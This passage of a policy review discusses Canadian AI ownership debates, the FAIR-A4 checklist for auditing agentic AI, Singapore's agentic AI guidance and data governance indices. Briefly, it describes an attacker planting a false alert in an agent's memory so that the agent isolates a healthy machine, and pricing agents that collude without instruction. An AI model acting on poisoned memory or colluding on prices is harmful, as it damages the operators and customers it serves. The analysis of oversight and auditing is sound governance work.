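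The patent count doesn't include openly published research either, which is Canada's strongest area. *State of AI in Canada* ranks the country third for highly cited AI publications but describes its national computing resources as constrained. A shortage of computing power can stop a company from building a product even if it owns the patents. The count also gives a trivial patent the same weight as a fundamental one, which makes China's 60% share hard to interpret.

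Hinton is a patent agent who works for Canadian technology companies, according to the Balsillie School of International Affairs' *Jim Hinton* profile, so he has a professional interest in patents. His data are still good evidence that foreign companies own a large part of what Canadians patent, but much weaker evidence about who leads in AI.

The study ends with a general call to reorient innovation policy. Hinton was more specific, telling the parliamentary committee that public research money should come with conditions. He cited the US Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which lets universities own inventions from federally funded research but generally requires a company with exclusive US rights to such an invention to manufacture it in the United States. He said Canada had just budgeted C$1.7 billion to attract foreign researchers without setting rules on who would benefit from their work.

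### Brandusescu on privatization

In *Challenging Privatization in Governance by AI*, Brandusescu (2025) distinguishes governance of AI, the rules people make for the technology, from governance by AI, in which automated systems manage people or take over public work. For example, an employer might let software decide whom to hire and fire. She argues that large technology companies shape the rules while selling the systems, and that public money helps them do it.

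Her main example is Cohere, a Toronto developer of large language models. In December 2024 the federal government announced C$240 million to help it expand its computing capacity. The same month, journalists reported that Palantir's customers could use Cohere's models through Palantir's Foundry software. Human rights groups, including Amnesty International, have criticized Palantir over its work for US immigration enforcement.

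Brandusescu writes that such partnerships signal "the future privatization of public assets", but she does not identify an asset that either company has taken over or show that anyone used Cohere's models in the abuses she describes. Her evidence supports the more modest complaint that the government set no limits on the partners a company could take on after receiving public money.

She cites Element AI as a warning about what could happen to Cohere. The federal and Quebec governments had funded the Montreal company heavily before ServiceNow, a US software company, bought it in 2020 for what she says was C$230 million. Cohere has since looked stronger than Element AI did. In August 2025, a funding round valued it at US$6.8 billion. Two Canadian venture firms led the round, and the US chipmakers Nvidia and AMD took part. The deal made a cheap sale less likely, but it also gave foreign companies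 a stake.

Brandusescu attributes thousands of layoffs at Meta, Google and other companies to automation. Her source is a list of layoffs, which cannot establish why they happened. She later cites economists who found that chatbots had little effect on the labour market, which is hard to reconcile with her claim of substantial job losses.

Her figure for water is weaker still. She writes that ChatGPT uses 519 millilitres to produce a 100-word email, citing an article by Pengfei Li and colleagues. But the article estimated that GPT-3, an older model, used half a litre for roughly 10 to 50 medium-length responses. In August 2025 Google estimated that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.26 millilitres, about 2,000 times less than Brandusescu's number. The comparison is rough, because Google left out the water that power stations use and a typical prompt may need less work than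 an email. Even so, 519 millilitres is far too high to use as a general figure. Her examples of data centres in drought-stricken parts of Spain and the United States support the environmental case better, because a site's total consumption matters most there.

She makes five recommendations:

- **Conditional investment:** Ottawa should set criteria and measurable goals for public investment in AI companies, and disclose the free software trials that departments accept.
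- **A human rights list:** The government should list companies linked to abuses and remove Palantir from its list of pre-qualified AI suppliers.
- **Mandatory assessments:** Every company operating in Canada should have to complete an algorithmic impact assessment, as federal departments already do for automated decisions.
- **Independent oversight:** Outsiders should check companies' ethical frameworks, and the International Labour Organization should give content moderators' unions a role in its work on AI.
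- **Learning from failure:** Canadians should openly discuss public investments that went wrong.

The assessments would matter most, because they would reach companies that receive no public money. Brandusescu does not estimate what the assessments would cost or say whether a small business using a scheduling tool would face the same duties as a bank. In *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, she and Renee Sieber also call for workers to have stronger rights over their data and for the public to participate at every stage of legislation.

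### Owning AI or restraining it

Both papers propose attaching conditions to public investment, but their agreement is not fully independent. Hinton and Blais-Savoie rely on a 2021 report by Brandusescu for two of their criticisms: that the AI institutes work heavily with foreign corporations, and that Canadian start-ups design products to attract a foreign buyer.

Hinton wants the conditions to keep patents and profits in Canada, while Brandusescu also wants them to govern how a company behaves. Cohere would meet Hinton's standard but fail Brandusescu's if it stayed Canadian-owned and sold more through Palantir.

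They also disagree about what regulation can achieve. Hinton told the committee, "We can't regulate these digital systems that we don't own or control." Brandusescu's mandatory assessments depend on Canada being able to do so. Her position is supported by the EU, which owns relatively few AI patents per person but has passed the most ambitious AI law of any democracy, and some foreign companies apply its standards worldwide, as Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* (2026) describes. But the EU has more than ten times Canada's population, and it has begun to soften and delay parts of that law. Canada's retreat on its Digital Services Tax suggests that Hinton is at least partly right about a smaller market.

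### The case for open research and foreign investment

Canada gains from foreign companies even when they own the patents. Their laboratories pay Canadian researchers and train people who may later start companies. ISED describes Canada as a "platform country" that both attracts and loses talent. If the government insisted that Google or Samsung leave patents in Canada, either could put its next laboratory elsewhere. Hinton replies that the United States and Finland impose conditions without losing researchers, though the United States has a much larger market to offer in return.

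Open research also benefits small countries disproportionately. Most AI research happens outside Canada, so Canadian companies have more to learn from foreign publications than foreigners have to learn from Canadian ones.

Selling to a large foreign company can make sense for the inventor too, since the buyer may already have the customers and capital that a start-up lacks. Gallini and Hollis, in *To Sell or Scale Up*, treat such sales as one possible reason why Canada gets less from its research than comparable countries. Many start-ups with Canadian founders are already based abroad in their early years. CIGI's *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It* cites a study in which only a third of the high-potential ones launched in 2024 had their headquarters in Canada. Some of those founders may already have been living abroad, so the figure does not measure how many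 companies left.

Hinton's example understates what users of AI gain. He describes a Canadian employer who replaces a worker earning $50,000 with a foreign AI system costing $25,000, and stresses that the $25,000 leaves the country. The employer keeps the other $25,000. The worker still loses a job, but taxes and retraining would address that more directly than patents would.

Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University, is similarly doubtful about competing on scale. Ivey Business School's *Canada's AI strategy will depend on sovereignty and smart partnerships* (2026) focuses on the practical question of where a middle power can still exert control. For public money, one answer would be to make a company repay its grant if a foreign buyer acquires it within a set period. Founders could still sell, and taxpayers would recover some money.

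### What the June 2026 strategy did

The federal government's AI strategy, *AI for All*, adopts some of Hinton's language. It calls for keeping Canadian talent and intellectual property in the country and supports domestic computing capacity. But the strategy does not mention patents, and according to Mondaq's *Canada's AI Strategy Starts but Falls Short on Ensuring Patent Protection*, its only concrete measure on intellectual property is to extend two existing programmes that help small businesses, ElevateIP and IP Assist. Hinton had already told the committee that programmes of this kind were good but far too small.

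Its main goal is adoption, as the Canadian Science Policy Centre's *Beyond the AI Arms Race* notes, although it makes public trust a condition of success. Hinton calls adoption "a folly" if Canada does not own the technology, and Brandusescu would restrict adoption where AI replaces public servants or harms workers.

Brandusescu got less of what she wanted. Impact assessments are still required only for the federal government's own automated decisions. For private companies, the framework relies on voluntary compliance and names no clear oversight authority, according to Just Security. The government went further on ownership in its November 2026 definition of a sovereign provider, but it does not limit the provider's customers or partners.

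## AI agents, national data rules and multilateral governance

Canadian ownership of an AI system does not settle who is responsible for its actions, especially when it acts on its own. *FAIR-A4* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Fitz-Gerald, 2026) proposes a checklist for agentic AI, meaning AI that keeps a memory, uses software tools and takes actions with little human input. Abbas Yazdinejad, a computer scientist at the University of Regina, published it at the end of eight months as a Balsillie Scholar. His co-authors are Hadis Karimipour, an engineer at the University of Calgary, and Fitz-Gerald, the school's director.

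### Why data rules do not fit agents

The checklist extends the FAIR principles, guidelines for scientific data that Mark Wilkinson and colleagues published in 2016. Under these principles, data should be findable through a catalogue, accessible on stated terms, interoperable with other systems and reusable by other researchers. Research funders and journals have since added the principles to their policies.

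Unlike a dataset, which does nothing until someone uses it, an agent remembers earlier events, calls outside tools, and changes its surroundings and its own state as it works, so a description written at its release soon goes out of date. Yazdinejad and colleagues find similar problems with the usual documents for AI. A model card, which describes how developers trained a model and what it is for, cannot explain a decision that depended on something the agent stored last week. Human reviewers cannot keep up with a system that acts in milliseconds. An ordinary log might record "IP address blocked at 14:03:12" without the reason for the block.

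The authors describe an agent with two equations:

a_t = π(m_t, o_t, T, P)

m_(t+1) = u(m_t, o_t, a_t)

- **a_t** is the action the agent takes at time t.
- **π** is its decision rule, typically a trained model.
- **m_t** is its memory at that time, meaning stored content that an inspector could read.
- **o_t** is what it currently observes.
- **T** is the set of tools available to it.
- **P** is the governing policy, the rules that people have set for it.
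- **u** is the update rule, which combines the current memory, observation and action into the next memory, **m_(t+1)**.

The paper represents a system that only makes predictions as y = f(x, D), where the model f, built on the dataset D, turns an input x into an output y. Documents about f and D cover most of what an auditor needs. Agents are harder to govern because they also have an update rule, by which each action changes the memory that shapes later actions. Two copies of one agent can therefore behave differently after a month in different offices.

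The equations omit two things that an investigator would want when reconstructing a decision. T lists the tools but not the results they return, and π stays fixed over time, although according to the paper an agent's decision rule can change during use. Both are easy to add to the equations.

### The eight properties

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Findable | A registry of the agent's tools, capabilities and types of memory |
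| Accessible | Permissions that set which tools the agent may call, and when |
| Interoperable | Standard formats for memory entries and tool calls, so that any auditor can read them |
| Reusable | Versioned logs from which investigators can replay a decision |
| Auditable | A "provenance graph" for each action, linking it to the memory, tools, reasoning steps and evidence behind it |
| Accountable | A responsible person or organisation for memory, tools, policies and oversight |
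| Actionable | Controls that work while the agent runs, such as kill switches and rate limits |
| Attributable | A trail from every output back to its data sources and the governing policy |

Some of these overlap. Yazdinejad and colleagues reply that replay reproduces a decision, an audit explains it and attribution establishes who is responsible for it. But a provenance graph that already includes the memory, tools and evidence would contain most of the trail that attribution requires, so a regulator could probably combine the two.

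### The power-network example

In the paper's hypothetical example, a security team uses an agent to protect a regional power distribution network. The agent detects traffic suggesting that an intruder is moving from one machine to another. It searches its memory for past incidents, known attack patterns and the importance of the machines involved, and finds an earlier alert from the same part of the network.

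The agent then consults the team's alert system, a threat intelligence service and a library of response plans, and connects to the firewall. The alert system returns a high correlation score, and the intelligence service flags the source address as malicious. The agent's confidence now exceeds the threshold the team's leaders set for containment. Within seconds, before any analyst knows of the alert, the agent isolates the machine and blocks a range of addresses. It saves the memory entries, tool outputs and reasoning in a provenance graph, so reviewers can later replay the decision and trace it to its sources.

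Nobody can approve an action at that speed, so humans keep control mainly by setting in advance how sure the agent must be before it acts. The leaders who chose that threshold are accountable for it.

This is an illustration. The authors did not build or test such a system, so they have no evidence that reviewers with a provenance graph reach better conclusions than reviewers with an ordinary log. Everything in the story also goes right. If an attacker had planted the earlier alert in the agent's memory, the graph would accurately record a convincing reason for cutting off a healthy machine that the network needed. The trail might help investigators find the false entry, but only after the machine had been cut off.

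### Explanation and replay

Even an accurate log may not show what caused an action. A language model's written reasoning is another of its outputs, and it can omit what influenced the decision. A provenance graph shows that the agent retrieved the old alert, but not whether the alert affected its decision. Investigators could test this by rerunning the decision without the alert. If the agent still isolated the machine, the alert was not decisive. FAIR-A4 would require the logs needed for this test, but the authors say that replay concerns "reproduction, not explanation" and do not suggest using it this way.

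Replay also requires the original model. Many organisations rent a model from an outside company, which may update or retire it. Investigators can substitute saved answers for a tool that has changed since, but they have no substitute for a model that no longer exists. A buyer could require the provider to keep old versions available for several years, though the paper does not propose this. To deal with randomness, the paper proposes logging the chosen action, the random seed and the probabilities of the possible actions, so that a reviewer can check the choice as a draw from a known distribution. That should work for a model the operator runs itself, but an outside provider may not reveal the probabilities or let customers fix the seed.

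Yazdinejad and colleagues call FAIR-A4 an "initial attempt", say it deals with governance rather than implementation, and intend it to supplement model cards and risk frameworks. These limits are reasonable for a short paper, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that certifiers could measure the eight properties. The paper does not specify how complete a provenance graph must be, or how closely a "near-deterministic" replay must match the original. It also does not discuss the cost of keeping such records or who may read them, which would matter in a hospital, where an agent's memory could contain patients' files.

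### Singapore's earlier framework

The paper says there is "no precedent" for governing systems that decide through changes in memory, tool use and state. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority had already published guidance for organisations that use such systems. Version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) came out in May, three months before FAIR-A4, and drew on feedback from more than 60 companies. Yazdinejad and colleagues do not cite it.

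IMDA recommends a central catalogue of agents, only the permissions each task needs, named responsibilities, logs of actions and a way to take a faulty agent offline. These measures cover much of what "findable", "accessible", "accountable" and "actionable" mean in FAIR-A4. FAIR-A4 is probably more original in requiring a replayable record and a provenance graph for every action.

IMDA also starts by asking whether to use an agent at all, a question missing from the power-network example. In one of its case studies, the software company Dayos sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human review. An agent handles the safest 60% and needs an engineer's approval for the next 30%. It does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Under that rule, the agent in the power network could not have isolated the machine. An attack that spreads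 in seconds may justify a different rule, but the operator would need to make that case before considering logs.

The Singapore guidance is also more practical about outside suppliers. IMDA tells organisations to ask vendors for logs of tool calls and to restrict what the agent may do if a vendor cannot provide adequate controls. The guidance also covers failures among several agents, such as pricing agents that converge on higher prices without being told to collude, whereas FAIR-A4's equations describe one agent at a time.

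### An index of national data rules

Susan Ariel Aaronson, who spent part of 2025 at the school as a Balsillie Scholar, studies the data that AI depends on. She directs the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub at George Washington University, which owns and publishes an index of data governance in 68 countries and the EU. She explained why the index needs updating in a talk hosted by the school and announced in *Data Governance is not Meeting its Potential to Govern AI* (2025).

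The first edition covered 51 countries and the EU. In *DataGovHub Paradigm for a Comprehensive Approach to Data Governance*, Aaronson, Struett and Zable asked 26 yes-or-no questions in six categories: strategy, regulation, responsibility, government structure, public participation and international commitments. The questions included whether a country had a data protection law, an open data portal or an AI strategy. They scored each answer 1 or 0, averaged the answers within each category, then averaged the six category scores to give a mark out of 100.

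Under this method, a government gains about 4.2 points for an AI strategy but only 3.3 for a data protection law, because strategy has four questions and regulation has five. It also gains 4.2 points for a binding trade agreement on data flows, so Canada can earn credit for the kind of commitment that Appleton regards as a loss of sovereignty.

The index's most important limit, which Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge, is that it does not measure whether policies work. They cannot tell whether an ethics framework is "anything more than bluster". They rely largely on what governments put online, so a policy they cannot find may still exist. The fourth edition shows that a yes in the index can reveal little about how a government carries out a policy. Most governments in the sample had asked the public for comments on data policy, but only four had listened and responded, according to George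 Washington University's *New Report Finds the U.S. Has A Lot of Catching Up* (2024).

A "yes" answer can also become outdated quickly. The university praised the United States for President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. A high score also does not indicate strength in AI, since the United States lagged far behind the other G7 countries on the index while its companies led the field.

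Aaronson thinks the index no longer keeps up with AI because the technology is changing quickly, enforcement of existing rules is weak, and developers want material that those rules barely cover, such as creative posts on Reddit and Instagram. The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub asked in its *Data Governance Mapping Consultation* which indicators were missing or out of date, but no revised index appears to have followed. If a new version kept the rule that at least one government must be adopting a policy before it can become an indicator, it could show which countries are behind the leaders, but not what every country has failed to do.

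In *Data Governance Is Not Ready for AI*, an essay for CIGI, Aaronson (2024) argues more broadly that governments regulate AI and data separately, although developers build models from data gathered across many countries. Outsiders know little about what the datasets contain, and the few companies able to build large models may have no incentive to make those datasets representative. World Trade Organization members agreed on a draft text on e-commerce in July 2024, but it has no binding rule on the free flow of data and does not mention AI.

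Her diagnosis is persuasive for international rules but less so for the EU's AI Act, which she says contains relatively little about data. Article 10 of the Act, however, requires developers of high-risk systems to use relevant and sufficiently representative training data. Parts of her remedy can also conflict, because stronger privacy and copyright protection can remove material that would have made a dataset more complete. Governments would have to decide whether protection or completeness comes first for each kind of data.

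### African priorities

Lower-income countries tend to score worst on Aaronson's index, but they might not address their most urgent problems by copying the top scorers' laws. A recent paper by Mulugeta Dinbabo, Oluwaseyi Agboola and Bezawork Kassa, *Africa's AI Governance Requires Understanding Regional Priorities to Contain Socio-economic Gaps*, starts from income inequality. According to the Balsillie Papers' summary, the paper warns that AI, despite its promise, threatens to displace low- to middle-skilled workers in routine cognitive tasks. Examples include data entry and basic bookkeeping. If these workers' wages fall while owners and specialists gain, inequality grows.

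The International Monetary Fund's *AI Adoption and Inequality* (2025) complicates that prediction. It uses household data and an economic model to show that AI could reduce wage inequality, because it can displace high earners as well. High earners may still gain if AI makes them more productive or raises the return on their investments. The effect in Africa also depends on who does routine office work. Where most people farm or trade informally, a clerk may earn more than the average worker. Automating that work could then narrow the wage gap while closing off one of the main routes out of poverty.

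Inequality between countries may matter more than inequality within them. THE Journal's *Report Finds AI Will Reshape Work More than Replace It* (2026) describes research finding that countries with fewer skilled workers face less disruption from AI but risk being left behind. According to a paper on the website of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, Africa has well under 1% of the world's data centre capacity, and governance commitments that go beyond what the infrastructure can support will not be carried out. A government that accepts this evidence would probably spend first on electricity, internet access and computing, and address the displacement of clerks later.

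Dinbabo and colleagues rightly insist on regional priorities, but African countries also differ from one another. In the first edition of Aaronson's index, South Africa and Kenya scored well above Uganda and Ethiopia. In *Priorities for Africa*, Tombe and Kilungu (2026) accordingly discuss both national and global governance.

### Use by the UN and standards bodies

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025 as a forum for all member states, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. There is no sign that the Dialogue or any standards body has cited or used FAIR-A4, Aaronson's index or the paper on Africa. This means little for FAIR-A4, which appeared only after the date set for the Geneva meeting. The index has been available for years, and its clearest reuse is academic, by the QoG Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which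 includes it in a catalogue of data for researchers.

The paper on Africa best fits the Dialogue, where governments can argue about whose problems should come first. African researchers have already made a similar case there. The African Observatory on Responsible AI's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input* argues that AI brings Africans opportunities and challenges unlike those elsewhere. Aaronson's index would be more useful to a separate UN working group on data governance. Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance* explains that UN members have set a goal of responsible, equitable and interoperable data governance. The index could show the working group which countries have the basic laws and institutions, though the group would need other evidence on enforcement. Brandusescu's proposal for the International Labour Organization suggests that specialised agencies may suit some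 AI problems better than a general forum.

FAIR-A4 is too technical for a diplomatic meeting and fits standards bodies better. It calls on them to set requirements for memory formats, tool interfaces, decision records and the assignment of responsibility. Companies have already developed their own interfaces. IMDA lists Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent Protocol, which connects agents to one another. A standards body would probably have to build on these protocols, but FAIR-A4 mentions neither. Decision records may be a better place to start, because companies have less reason to volunteer evidence that could be used against them.

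Governments could act sooner through their own purchasing. Yazdinejad and colleagues suggest that buyers ask whether they can inspect an agent's capabilities and memory types, restrict its actions, audit its reasons and stop it. These four questions leave out who is responsible when the agent fails, even though accountability is one of the eight properties. Canada could put all five questions into federal contracts without waiting for a UN agreement or breaching CUSMA's digital trade rules.
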